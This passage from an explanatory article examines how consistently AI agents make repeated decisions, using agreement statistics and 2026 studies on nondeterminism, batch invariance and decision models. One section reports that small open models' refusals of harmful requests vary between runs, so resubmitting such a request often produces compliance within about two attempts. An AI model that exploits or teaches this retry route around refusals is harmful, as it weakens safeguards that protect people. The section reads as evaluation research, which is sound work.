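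Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, where expected disagreement is calculated by pairing all the decisions in the study at random. For yes-or-no decisions, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, with a small correction for sample size. *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation* mentions that alpha can also handle ordered or numerical scales and missing values. Handling missing values is useful when some runs time out.

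The one-way ICC in the equation above has a term for the case but none for the order of the runs, so it too treats runs as interchangeable. For two outcomes, it equals Fleiss' kappa, apart from small-sample corrections. In *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015) argue that kappa is best understood as a measure of reliability, like the ICC. They consider "chance agreement" arbitrary because nobody can say how an appraiser would measure blindly.

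Gwet's AC1 also pools the runs, but for two outcomes its chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), which can't exceed 0.5. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the general formula and explains that Gwet proposed it because kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything.

### How the approval rate changes kappa

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent twice on each of 100 requests, and the two runs agree on 96 of them. The next table compares an agent that approves half its cases with one that approves 3%.

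| Statistic | Half approved | 3% approved |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92 | 0.31 or 0.32, depending on the labels |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| One-way ICC | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

For the second agent, chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942, so Fleiss' kappa is (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31.

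The second agent's low kappa is justified because most of its approvals did not repeat. It refused 95 requests twice, approved one twice and split on four, so its 96% agreement comes almost entirely from refusals. Only two of its six approvals were on a request that the other run also approved. A customer whose request it approved would therefore have only a one-in-three chance of approval on a second run. For the first agent, which approved 48 requests twice and refused 48 twice, the chance is 96%.

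AC1 measures how steady an agent's decisions are, but it cannot show whether the agent distinguishes one case from another. An agent that approved 3% of requests at random, without reading them, would agree with itself across two runs on 94% of requests and get an AC1 of 0.94, while its kappa would be 0.

The verbal grades that often accompany these statistics make the confusion worse. The usual scale, by Landis and Koch, rates values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports one pair of clinicians whose diagnoses of a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so their agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the kappa scale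 to AC1.

Erdmann and colleagues show how much kappa can change when accuracy stays the same. A medical test that is right for 95% of healthy people and 95% of sick people has a kappa of 0.81 if half the population is sick. If 1% is sick, kappa is 0.14, which counts as poor on a common scale. The estimate of kappa also becomes very imprecise. In their simulations, a study of 100 people from a population where 1% is sick, with four readings each, gives kappa a standard error of 0.13, almost as large as kappa itself. They also cite an example with two appraisers and 100 subjects in which changing a single rating reduces kappa from 1.0 to 0.66.

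For an agent, it seems best to report the pair disagreement rate together with the approval rate, since a reader can calculate kappa or AC1 from them. If one decision is rare, the evaluator should also report how often that decision repeats across runs, as in the one-in-three figure above.

### How factories check inspectors

Attribute agreement analysis is a version of the gauge study for factory inspectors who sort products into categories. It compares each inspector's repeated ratings with one another, different inspectors' ratings with each other, and the ratings with a known standard. For an agent, the equivalent is to compare repeated runs under one wording, runs under different wordings, and the agent's decisions with the right ones.

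A small data set in Minitab's *Attribute Agreement Analysis* shows how they differ. Two appraisers each rate three items twice.

| Item | Standard | Appraiser 1 | Appraiser 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Good, Good | Good, Bad |
| 2 | Bad | Good, Bad | Good, Bad |
| 3 | Bad | Bad, Bad | Good, Good |

Appraiser 1 gives the same rating both times on two items and is right about both. Appraiser 2 is consistent only on item 3, and is wrong about it both times. No item gets the same rating all four times.

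The percentages depend on what counts as a match. OriginLab's *Algorithm for Attribute Agreement Analysis*, from another statistics package, counts an item as a match only if every trial agrees, so Appraiser 1 matches the standard on 67% of items. Minitab's simplified report gives credit for each correct rating, which raises Appraiser 1's figure to 83%. Like the unstable-case share, the stricter percentage has the drawback of depending on the number of trials.

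For *attribute agreement analysis*, Minitab recommends at least 50 samples, and many samples with few repeats rather than few samples with many repeats. It cites an AIAG guideline that a kappa of at least 0.75 indicates good agreement, with 0.90 preferred. Both agents give the same decision on repeat runs for 96% of requests, but the one that approves half its cases scores well above 0.75 and the one that approves 3% scores well below it.

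A test of statistical significance is a much weaker check. In Minitab's *Example of Attribute Agreement Analysis*, inspectors of printed textiles match their own ratings on 86% to 100% of samples, and each has a p-value of 0.0000. The test rules out only guessing, so an agent that contradicts itself on one refund in seven could also pass.

Advice on choosing cases conflicts. Minitab encourages users of its simplified report to select equal numbers of good and bad products, which keeps chance agreement about the same from one evaluation to the next. Erdmann and colleagues call a balanced sample a mistake when calculating kappa, because kappa depends on how common each category is. In their example, based on a study of chest examinations, the same error rates give a kappa of 0.50 if 10% of patients have the sign and 0.10 if 1% do.

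A representative sample of 100 requests may contain only three that deserve approval. An evaluator can test extra cases of the rare kind, calculate the pair disagreement rate for each kind, and weight each rate by that kind's share of the real workload. If runs disagree on 20% of complaints with a missing receipt and 1% of the others, and missing receipts make up 3% of complaints, the overall rate is about 1.6%.

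### Estimating error rates without a standard

Agreement statistics don't separate wrongful approvals from wrongful refusals. The third comparison in an attribute study also needs a known right answer, or reference value, for each case, and a group of Dutch statisticians has studied what to do without one. De Mast and Van Wieringen (2007), in *Measurement system analysis for categorical data*, build a statistical model for kappa. Van Wieringen and De Mast (2008), in *Measurement system analysis for binary data*, use a latent class model to estimate the repeatability and reproducibility of pass-fail inspections when no reference values exist. *A Comparison of Methods for the Evaluation of Binary Measurement Systems* (2005) had already identified this model as the most promising candidate.

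The model assumes that every case belongs to one of two hidden classes, such as "deserves a refund" and "doesn't". The agent has one probability of approving cases in the first class and another for the second. Runs on the same case are independent given its class.

Suppose 30% of 1,000 requests deserve a refund, and the agent approves 90% of the time on those and 5% of the time on the rest. Three runs on each request should then give about 219 requests with three approvals, 78 with two, 103 with one and 600 with none. An evaluator can calculate the 30%, the 90% and the 5% from these four counts alone. Two runs would not be enough, because they would give only two independent counts for three unknowns.

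For agents, the model's weak point is its assumption that all cases in a class are equally hard. *Measurement system analysis for binary inspection* points out that this assumption fails whenever an inspector turns a continuous property into pass or fail, because borderline items behave differently from clear ones. Agents also repeat mistakes. If a misleading clause in the policy leads the agent to approve 50 undeserving requests in every run, the statistical model will count all 50 as deserving. The hidden classes describe how the agent sorts its cases, and only an outside reference can show whether it does so correctly.

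### The ICC on agent benchmarks

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied the one-way ICC to AI agents. They scored each run as right or wrong on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that call for reasoning and tools, at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES tests whether an agent can combine information from several documents, and they used a sample of 50 of its questions. They ran most models 64 times on each question, and a more expensive research agent eight times.

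The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES. The abstract gives a FRAMES maximum of 0.712, but two models in the results exceed it. The paper treats values below 0.50 as poor reliability and values of at least 0.75 as good, and it recommends trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves.

Mustahsan and colleagues' main example is GAIA's hardest level. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered correctly in 6.6% of runs and had an ICC of 0.304, while the newer GPT-5 answered correctly in 44.2% and had an ICC of 0.629. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable, and suggest that its better reasoning makes it succeed or fail on hard questions "more deterministically".

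The published figures allow a check on this. The paper reports the ICC and the variance between questions, which together give the variance between runs. Doubling that gives the pair disagreement rate. The last column of the next table is calculated from these figures and does not appear in the paper.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Implied pair disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 15.7% |
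| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 10.8% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12.2% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 12.8% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 8.7% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 18.9% |

On Level 3, the ICC was twice as high for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o, but disagreement between runs also doubled, from about 9% to 18% or 19%. (Calculating from accuracy instead of the between-question variance gives 18.3% for GPT-5.) GPT-5's runs agreed with one another more often than GPT-4o's only on Level 1.

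GPT-4o had little room to vary between runs on Level 3 because it failed almost every time. With an accuracy of 6.6%, the disagreement rate cannot exceed 12.3%, and GPT-4o reached about 70% of that maximum. GPT-5's maximum was 49.3%, and it reached less than 40% of it. The ICC measures disagreement relative to this maximum, so the paper is right that GPT-5's successes depend more on the question and less on luck than GPT-4o's. But in a program that relies on the model's answers, the outcome will change between runs about twice as often with GPT-5 as with GPT-4o.

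GPT-5 was about equally repeatable on the two benchmarks, with an implied pair disagreement of about 18% on FRAMES and 19% on GAIA Level 3. Its ICC was lower on FRAMES (0.496) than on GAIA Level 3 (0.629) because its success rates varied less from question to question on FRAMES.

Like Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, these rates count two different wrong answers as agreement, so GPT-4o's answers on Level 3 may have varied much more than 9% suggests.

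The paper's ICC formula also overestimates the ICC, because it uses the variance of the questions' average scores as the variance between questions without subtracting the run noise that remains in those averages. The error is considerable with two runs but hardly matters with 64. For GPT-5 on Level 3, the published estimate falls from 0.686 with two runs to 0.658 with four and 0.629 with 64. The uncorrected noise alone would raise the 64-run estimate to 0.685 with two runs and 0.659 with four.

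Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the decline to regression to the mean and conclude that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 runs on easier questions and about 32 on harder ones. Much of that apparent need for extra runs comes from bias in the formula. Subtracting the noise, as in the refund study, removes most of this bias even with two runs per question, but the estimate will still be imprecise with only 26 questions, as on Level 3.

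### Clinical studies with repeated runs

Medical researchers often test language models by asking the same question several times. For *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models score 122 case summaries by medical students. The models gave each summary six scores, two that could be 0 or 1 and four that could range from 0 to 2. The researchers tried four prompt styles and ran every combination five times at temperature zero.

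Claude Sonnet 4 was almost perfectly repeatable, with both the ICC and Fleiss' kappa at 0.99 or above. The two statistics diverged for other models, especially when the prompt contained neither worked examples nor a request to reason step by step.

| Model, simplest prompt | Published ICC (average of five runs) | ICC for a single run (calculated) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
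| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

Stadler and colleagues suggest that a high ICC with a lower kappa points to a systematic scoring bias, perhaps because a model anchors its scale differently from human experts. But a constant bias would not make a model score the same input differently from run to run.

Much of the gap arises because the study's ICC describes the average of five runs, which contains only a fifth of the run variance, while kappa compares single runs. Converting the ICC to a single run reduces 0.92 to about 0.70 and 0.88 to about 0.59. The ICC also treats a score of 1 in place of 2 as a smaller disagreement than 0 in place of 2, whereas kappa counts both as full disagreements. If a school plans to score each summary once, the single-run figures apply.

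In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots through their public websites, then repeated all of them about ten days later. Physicians judged whether the two answers to each question would lead a patient to do the same thing.

| Chatbot | Consistent pairs | Contradictory pairs | Kappa for "clinically acceptable" |
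|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 1 of 150 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 3 of 150 | 0.68 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.7% | 5 of 150 | 0.59 |

The kappas again look worse than the percentage agreement. Most answers were acceptable in both rounds, so a kappa of 0.78 corresponds to the same verdict on about 95% of questions, and 0.59 to about 84%. A third of the questions described emergencies, a deliberately high proportion, so the kappas would probably differ for the questions patients really send.

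A ten-day gap is also long for a measure of repeatability, which requires a short interval. Xiao and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had changed their models or settings during that time, and they do not attribute the differences to random sampling alone. Some of the differences may come from the physicians' judgements. The cause doesn't matter to a patient who asks twice in a fortnight, but an engineer trying to reduce the variation would need to separate these sources.

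### Repeated runs and different people

Data from Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, can be used to compare a model's agreement with itself to the agreement among human experts. The study used 36 electrocardiograms (ECGs), 24 from patients with a blocked coronary artery, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether an artery was blocked. Two language models read every ECG five times in separate chats. Five emergency specialists and five residents also took part, and each clinician read every ECG once.

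| Readings compared | Fleiss' kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs of ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.494 | 0.313 to 0.655 |
| Five emergency specialists | 0.399 | 0.226 to 0.555 |
| Five runs of Gemini 3 Pro | 0.244 | 0.089 to 0.389 |
| Five emergency residents | 0.086 | −0.044 to 0.211 |

ChatGPT's kappa measures repeatability, since it compares one reader with itself, while the specialists' kappa measures reproducibility, since it compares five different readers. The two values therefore don't support the conclusion that ChatGPT is at least as consistent as a specialist. Their intervals are also wide and overlapping.

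The difference follows from the same algebra as before. Suppose that on one ECG, doctor A says "yes" with probability *a* and doctor B with probability *b*. The chance that they disagree is:

*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) = *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) + (*a* − *b*)²

The first two terms on the right add up to the average rate at which each doctor would disagree with themselves. The last term adds the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between the doctors, such as how much abnormality each requires before saying "yes". If A always says "yes" and B always says "no", they disagree every time even though each is perfectly repeatable. The specialists' 0.399 could therefore arise even if each of the five would repeat all their own answers.

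Akar and colleagues had each doctor read the set only once, so their data cannot show how repeatable a doctor's readings are. A fair comparison would have the same doctor read the ECGs again after enough time to forget them. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial joints, reports agreement among three readers separately from agreement between each reader's first and second readings. To compare with a group of doctors, an evaluator would need several models, or at least several wordings.

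The kappas for runs and for doctors are comparable as measures of how much a patient's result depends on luck, whether in which doctor is on duty or in which model run occurs. If single runs gave "yes" about as often as the majority votes did, two ChatGPT runs would disagree on roughly 24% of these ECGs, two specialists on 30%, two Gemini runs on 37% and two residents on 44%. These rough estimates, calculated from the published kappas, apply only to this set of difficult ECGs.

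Agreement among runs is also weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among doctors. Runs of one model share its systematic errors, so a majority vote removes only the random ones. A vote among doctors also cancels some of the errors that come from their individual training and habits. The majority vote of ChatGPT's five runs missed 11 of the 24 blocked arteries, while that of the five specialists missed eight.

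## Experiments that send the same request again

The simplest test of repeatability is to send an agent the same request several times and compare the decisions. In 2026, researchers ran this test on hosted commercial models, open models running on their own machines, and a new kind of model that returns only a choice. How often the decisions differed depended on the model and on the software and hardware running it.

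### Why identical requests get different answers

One cause is the random sampling of tokens at temperatures above zero, which happens many times in an agent's run. *Agentic Security* (2026), which reviews AI tools for penetration testing, describes two customers who reran a scan on unchanged code with the same model version and got different numbers of findings. It also calculates that if a run contains *L* sampled decisions, and each comes out the same way twice with probability at most *q*, two runs take the same path with probability at most *q*ᴸ. For 50 decisions that each repeat 98% of the time, the limit is 36%. Two runs can still reach the same final decision by different paths, as Han's agent chains often did.

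Rounding errors remain even at temperature zero, and they depend on the order in which numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example that a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Research by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes the variation mainly to changes in the size of a server's batches of requests, which varies with traffic and alters the order of the sums. It rejects as the main cause the usual explanation, that parallel processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, because a model's calculations seldom contain a step where the finishing order matters. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the server.

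Engineers can remove this dependence. *CoRun* (2026) defines a calculation as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of which other requests share its batch and where it sits among them. Engineers usually achieve this by fixing how the GPU divides up and adds the numbers, even when another arrangement would be faster for a particular batch size. According to *Detent* (2026), the open-source model-serving programs vLLM and SGLang both have a batch-invariant mode.

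Customers of a hosted model can't switch this mode on, and often they can't control the sampling either. Of the 14 commercial deployments that Suzuki tested, eight rejected a temperature of zero, and four accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, found that its main hosted model returned a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical calls. It estimates that hosted models in the study behaved as if the temperature were between 0.5 and 0.9.

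### Fourteen commercial deployments

The contradictory answers about a blood glucose meter came from a much larger experiment by Suzuki. The five runs of that case on that day produced all three labels: one "Satisfied", one "Not satisfied" and three "Cannot determine". Seven of the ten pairs of runs therefore disagreed.

The experiment covered seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in two deployments, such as the provider's own service and a cloud platform. Each of the 70 cases combined one requirement with 12,000 to 500,000 characters of public regulatory documents. Suzuki sent every case to every deployment five times on each of two consecutive days. He set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed wherever the service accepted those settings, and left the models' reasoning at its default level.

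The next table shows how many of the 70 cases had at least one difference among the first day's five runs. The number before each slash is for the OpenAI, Claude or Gemini API, and the number after it is for Azure, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform.

| Model | Label differed | Cited passages differed | Any text differed | Pair disagreement rate (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 | 0% / 0% |
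| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 | 0% / 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 | 3.4% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 | 8.1% / 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 | 9.1% / 10.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 | 4.6% / 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 | 10.3% / 13.7% |

Ten of the 14 deployments changed at least one label within the day, and two more changed labels only between the two days. A count of zero changes doesn't prove stability, because five identical runs rule out only a change probability above 45% per run.

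The highest pair disagreement rate, 13.7%, is an average over 52 cases whose label never changed and 18 whose label changed often. On those 18, about 53% of pairs disagreed. If one run out of five differs from the rest, 40% of pairs disagree, and a three-to-two split gives 60%, so many of these cases must have been close to an even split. Over both days, the number of unstable cases for this deployment rose from 18 to 27, but the pair disagreement rate was slightly lower on the second day, at 11.4%.

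On the first day, 81 of the 101 label changes were to or from "Cannot determine", so most of the changes were about whether the documents contained an answer.

Neither temperature nor reasoning fully explains the variation. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that ran at temperature zero without reasoning, still changed its label on four cases through the Claude API. Suzuki also set reasoning to its lowest level on the eight deployments that allowed this, and the number of unstable cases went up on seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna, it rose from 14 to 42 through OpenAI's service and from 18 to 43 through Azure. Runs that hit the length limit before giving an answer counted as differences, but only 53 of Luna's 1,400 runs without reasoning did so.

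Shorter requests improved repeatability more for some models than for others. When requests contained only a few retrieved passages instead of whole documents, three deployments produced the same text word for word within a day on all 49 cases, while nine still changed their text on 48 or 49 of them.

#### Changing evidence behind the same label

Cited passages changed more often than labels on 12 of the 14 deployments and equally often on the other two. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, changed its label on 11 cases but cited a different part of the documents on 23. Claude Haiku 5.5, through the Claude API, gave the same label all five times but cited different passages on 30 cases. The passage counts are conservative because Suzuki treated two quotations as the same passage if they overlapped by even one character.

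For a refund agent, the equivalent would be approving the same refund on Monday because the goods arrived damaged and on Tuesday because they arrived late. The customer gets the same money, but a supervisor who checks the reasons may find only one of them valid.

#### Differences between routes and days

Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed steadier through Amazon Bedrock than through Anthropic's own service, with the same model version and settings. Its full text changed in 31 cases through Anthropic's service and two through Bedrock, a difference unlikely to be chance. Its labels changed in four cases through Anthropic's service and none through Bedrock, which could easily be chance. Suzuki found no clear difference in repeatability between routes for the other six models on the first day, but most of them changed their text on every case through both routes, which would have hidden a small effect.

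Bedrock's advantage did not last. In the later test with shorter requests, its runs of Haiku 4.5 matched word for word on the first day, but on the second day 24% of pairs differed, compared with 3% through the Claude API. One day's test is therefore not enough to choose a route.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is the clearest example of labels changing between days. Through each route, it gave each case the same label in all five runs on a given day. The second day's label differed from the first day's for one case through one route and for two cases through the other, although the model's name had not changed. A one-day test would have missed these changes.

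Suzuki measured these services from the outside and does not claim to know why they varied or to rank them. The 70 cases were also fairly similar, because all concerned one type of device and came from only 49 pairs of device and requirement.

### Switching batch invariance on and off

To isolate one cause of variation, Suzuki ran the same 70 cases on a private server with an open model, Gemma 4 31B. With temperature at zero and batch invariance on, all 700 outputs over two days were identical, character for character.

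A private server that handles one request at a time might be stable even without batch invariance. So Suzuki sent requests from eight senders at once, first with batch invariance on and then off, and changed nothing else.

| Gemma 4 31B, eight senders | Batch invariance on | Batch invariance off |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with any text difference | 0 of 70 | 58 of 70 |
| Cases with a label difference | 0 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
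| Time for 350 runs | 65.9 minutes | 55.9 minutes |

With random sampling ruled out, batching alone changed the label on 7% of cases. A second open model, Qwen3-32B, gave a similar result. Its label changed on 4 of 57 cases with batch invariance off, and there were no differences with it on. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, could not run with batch invariance on.

The extra time was 18%, but published figures vary widely. *BlockLock* (2026) found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled response times in its tests. *BlockLock*'s alternative, which fixes the shape of every batch and leaves the arithmetic unchanged, added only 5.4% to 6.9%. DeepSeek built batch invariance into its software, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as negligible for text generation.

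### Refusals by small open models

A decision to refuse a harmful request can also change from run to run. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 requests from two public safety benchmarks. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

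The next table gives each model's unstable-case share.

| Model | Temperature 0, five runs | Temperature 1, five runs | All 20 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The last column is higher partly because it covers more runs and combines different temperatures. The temperature-zero column is most comparable to Suzuki's test without batch invariance, which also used five runs and found label changes on 7% of cases. Larsen ran the models in batches without special settings for determinism. At temperature zero, Llama's five responses were identical on 73.4% of requests, compared with 17.6% for Qwen 2.5. Some label changes came from the grader, including at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 at temperature zero.

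Larsen finds that the models' decisions vary most on borderline requests, where more compliance goes with less stability. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because these models refused between 78% and 93% of the time, so a request that sometimes got full compliance usually had mixed labels and therefore counted as unstable. Better evidence is that most of the least stable requests involved copyright, where it is less obvious whether an answer does harm.

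Much of the variation was between refusal and partial compliance. If partial compliance is counted as refusal, the average share of unstable cases across all 20 configurations falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

How many runs an evaluator needs therefore depends on the temperature. For Llama, a single run matched the majority label of five runs on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly too high because the single run was one of the five. Larsen's models are small and far from the current frontier, so the percentages may not hold for larger systems.

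Unstable refusals also give users a reason to ask again. Among the 454 combinations of model and request with at least one fully compliant response, the median expected number of attempts before compliance was two. Customers could also resubmit requests to a refund agent. If the agent refuses a request 80% of the time and decides independently on each attempt, a customer who submits it five times has a 67% chance of at least one approval.

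### Models that return only a choice

In September 2026, TypeSafe introduced Jev, a "decision model" that takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each. Other companies soon released similar models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) explains that these models answer in a single pass without generating text, so they have no chain of sampled tokens that could diverge between runs.

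In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) put 1,273 exam questions to 13 hosted decision models three times. Depending on the model, 92.3% to 100% of questions got the same answer in all three runs. Four models repeated every answer and every probability exactly, including a decision version of GPT-6 Luna. In Suzuki's study, GPT-6 Luna had the most label changes at default settings. This difference doesn't show that the decision format made Luna more repeatable, because the two studies used different tasks and Freyer and colleagues don't know whether the two versions share the same underlying model.

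For the other models, the probabilities varied more than the answers. Jev chose the same answer in all three runs on 98.1% of questions, but all four of its probabilities were the same across runs on only 44.6%. Freyer and colleagues point out that this matters if a hospital accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.90 and sends the rest to a person. The same answer might get 0.91 in one run and 0.89 in the next, so one patient's case would go to a person and another's would not, even though the model chose the same answer for both.

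Subramanian sent 50 comparisons twice to five of these services. Four made the same choice both times on every comparison, and the fifth, d1-ultra, did so on 96% of the 47 comparisons that went through. d1-ultra's probabilities differed between the two runs by 0.039 on average and by as much as 0.111.

The probabilities also help predict which choices will change between runs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev five times on yes-or-no questions about whether an answer met a grading criterion. On one set of answers, about 3% of the verdicts changed, and Jev's average probability for each of those was between 0.4 and 0.6. An evaluator could therefore send cases in that range to a person without running every case several times. If the cut-off for action is 0.90 rather than 0.5, the cases to watch are those near 0.90.

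### The case for determinism

Suzuki argues that when language models prepare assessments for regulated work, the same documents, requirements and configuration should always produce the same output. To show that this is possible, Suzuki built a complete system that extracts text, finds relevant passages and judges each requirement. The system produced 776 assessments, and its output stayed identical when Suzuki interrupted it, changed the order of the documents, moved it to another machine with the same type of GPU, and ran it on a later day.

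Making the language model deterministic was not enough to make results repeatable. When Suzuki turned off batch invariance for the software that reads scanned pages, the extracted text changed in 13 of 42 documents. A common type of approximate search index returned the same results for only 5 of 33 queries after Suzuki added the documents in reverse order. An agent that looks things up can therefore give its main model different evidence to read.

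Determinism helps auditors. They can regenerate an old assessment to see exactly which passages and instructions produced it and to confirm that the system still gives the same result, which a stored copy cannot show. Determinism also makes changes easier to check. If a company replaces a model or edits a document and reruns its cases, every difference comes from that change. With a variable agent, the company would need repeated runs to separate the effect from ordinary variation. A 2025 European regulatory draft on AI in drug manufacturing would cover only models with deterministic output and exclude language models from critical uses.

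Suzuki works for the company that sells this system and has a provisional patent application on it. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the result, although several other groups have shown that the underlying method, batch invariance, works.

A more limited approach takes some decisions away from the model. *From Question to Evidence* (Bray, Green and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that wrote their own database queries with a system in which a model only interpreted the question and a fixed program did the analysis. The fixed programs gave the right answer with the right supporting records in all 110 runs, while the models that wrote queries did so in none of 330. The approach works only for questions that somebody has prepared a program for, but it follows directly from the *q*ᴸ limit in *Agentic Security*, since each decision removed from the model is one fewer that can vary.

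### What a fixed answer leaves uncertain

Suppose an agent approves a refund request in 55% of runs and refuses it in 45%. If an engineer makes the agent deterministic, the customer will always get the same answer, and the pair disagreement rate will be zero. The request is still borderline, but rerunning it no longer shows this.

Suzuki's own results show how arbitrary the fixed answer can be. When the deterministic system ran on a different type of GPU, 34 of the 776 labels changed. In 30 of these, the model had received exactly the same text, so small rounding differences were enough to change the answer. A second machine with the new GPU type reproduced the new answers exactly.

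Perfect determinism would also remove only the differences between reruns of the same request, not those caused by rewording it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a language model at temperature zero to label how scientific questions had turned out. When the same request ran again, the labels agreed with a kappa of 0.95 in one comparison and 0.91 in another. Kappa was only 0.68 when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning.

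*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more broadly against deterministic models because one fixed answer per request hides a model's uncertainty and its alternative lines of reasoning. It also reports that models that look perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail on paraphrased ones. This is a good reason to test a model with many samples and wordings, but a weaker reason to let a deployed agent decide refunds at random, because an evaluator can study the variation in testing and still give customers a fixed configuration.

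In reply to the argument about uncertainty, Suzuki similarly argues that the owner of a deterministic system can still deliberately vary its configuration and see which answers change. For decisions that need an audit trail, the best arrangement seems to be for the company to keep one fixed configuration for its records, test others regularly, and send the cases whose answers change to a person.

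### Repeated answers that are wrong

Repeating a request does not test whether the answer is right. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four models 30 expert-labeled questions about contracts and sent each request 12 times unchanged.

| Model | Same answer all 12 times | Right all 12 times | Wrong in the same way all 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 | 25 | 5 |
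| Jev | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 24 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 | 22 | 2 |

Gemini gave the same answers on every run, and a sixth of them were wrong. Terra's answers varied the most between runs, but it made the fewest errors that recurred every time. Zhang and colleagues found that majority voting brought only small and uncertain gains.

Occasionally a model repeats a mistake even though its answer is correct. In the experiment by Bray and colleagues, one small model answered a counting question five times and gave the right number, 17, every time. But its database query mislabelled the supporting records, and it returned nothing instead of zero when no records matched. More runs on the same data would have made the query look more reliable.

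Repeating an identical request also cannot show how an agent responds when something else changes. Zhang and colleagues asked the same 30 questions in four different ways, three times each, which kept the number of runs per question at 12. Claude Sonnet 5 always gave the same answer on 23 of the questions, down from 29 when the requests were identical.

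## Experiments that change wording, option order or model

An agent that always gives the same answer to one request may still answer differently if the wording, the order of the options or the model changes. Experiments that vary these things measure reproducibility. AI researchers usually call the effect of wording and layout "prompt sensitivity". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, treats prompt sensitivity separately from the effect of rerunning an identical prompt.

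### When a paraphrase is still the same case

In a gauge study, every appraiser measures the same part. Likewise, a paraphrase can stand in for an appraiser only if it keeps every fact that could affect the decision. Suppose a customer writes "the bank charged me twice" and the paraphrase reads "I think the bank may have charged me twice". The paraphrase is a weaker claim, so the case has changed and the right decision could be different.

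An evaluator can reword the company's instructions or the customer's message. The instructions are more like a factory appraiser, because the company applies them to every case. The customer's wording comes with the case, but a company that pays according to the facts should still treat two messages with the same facts alike.

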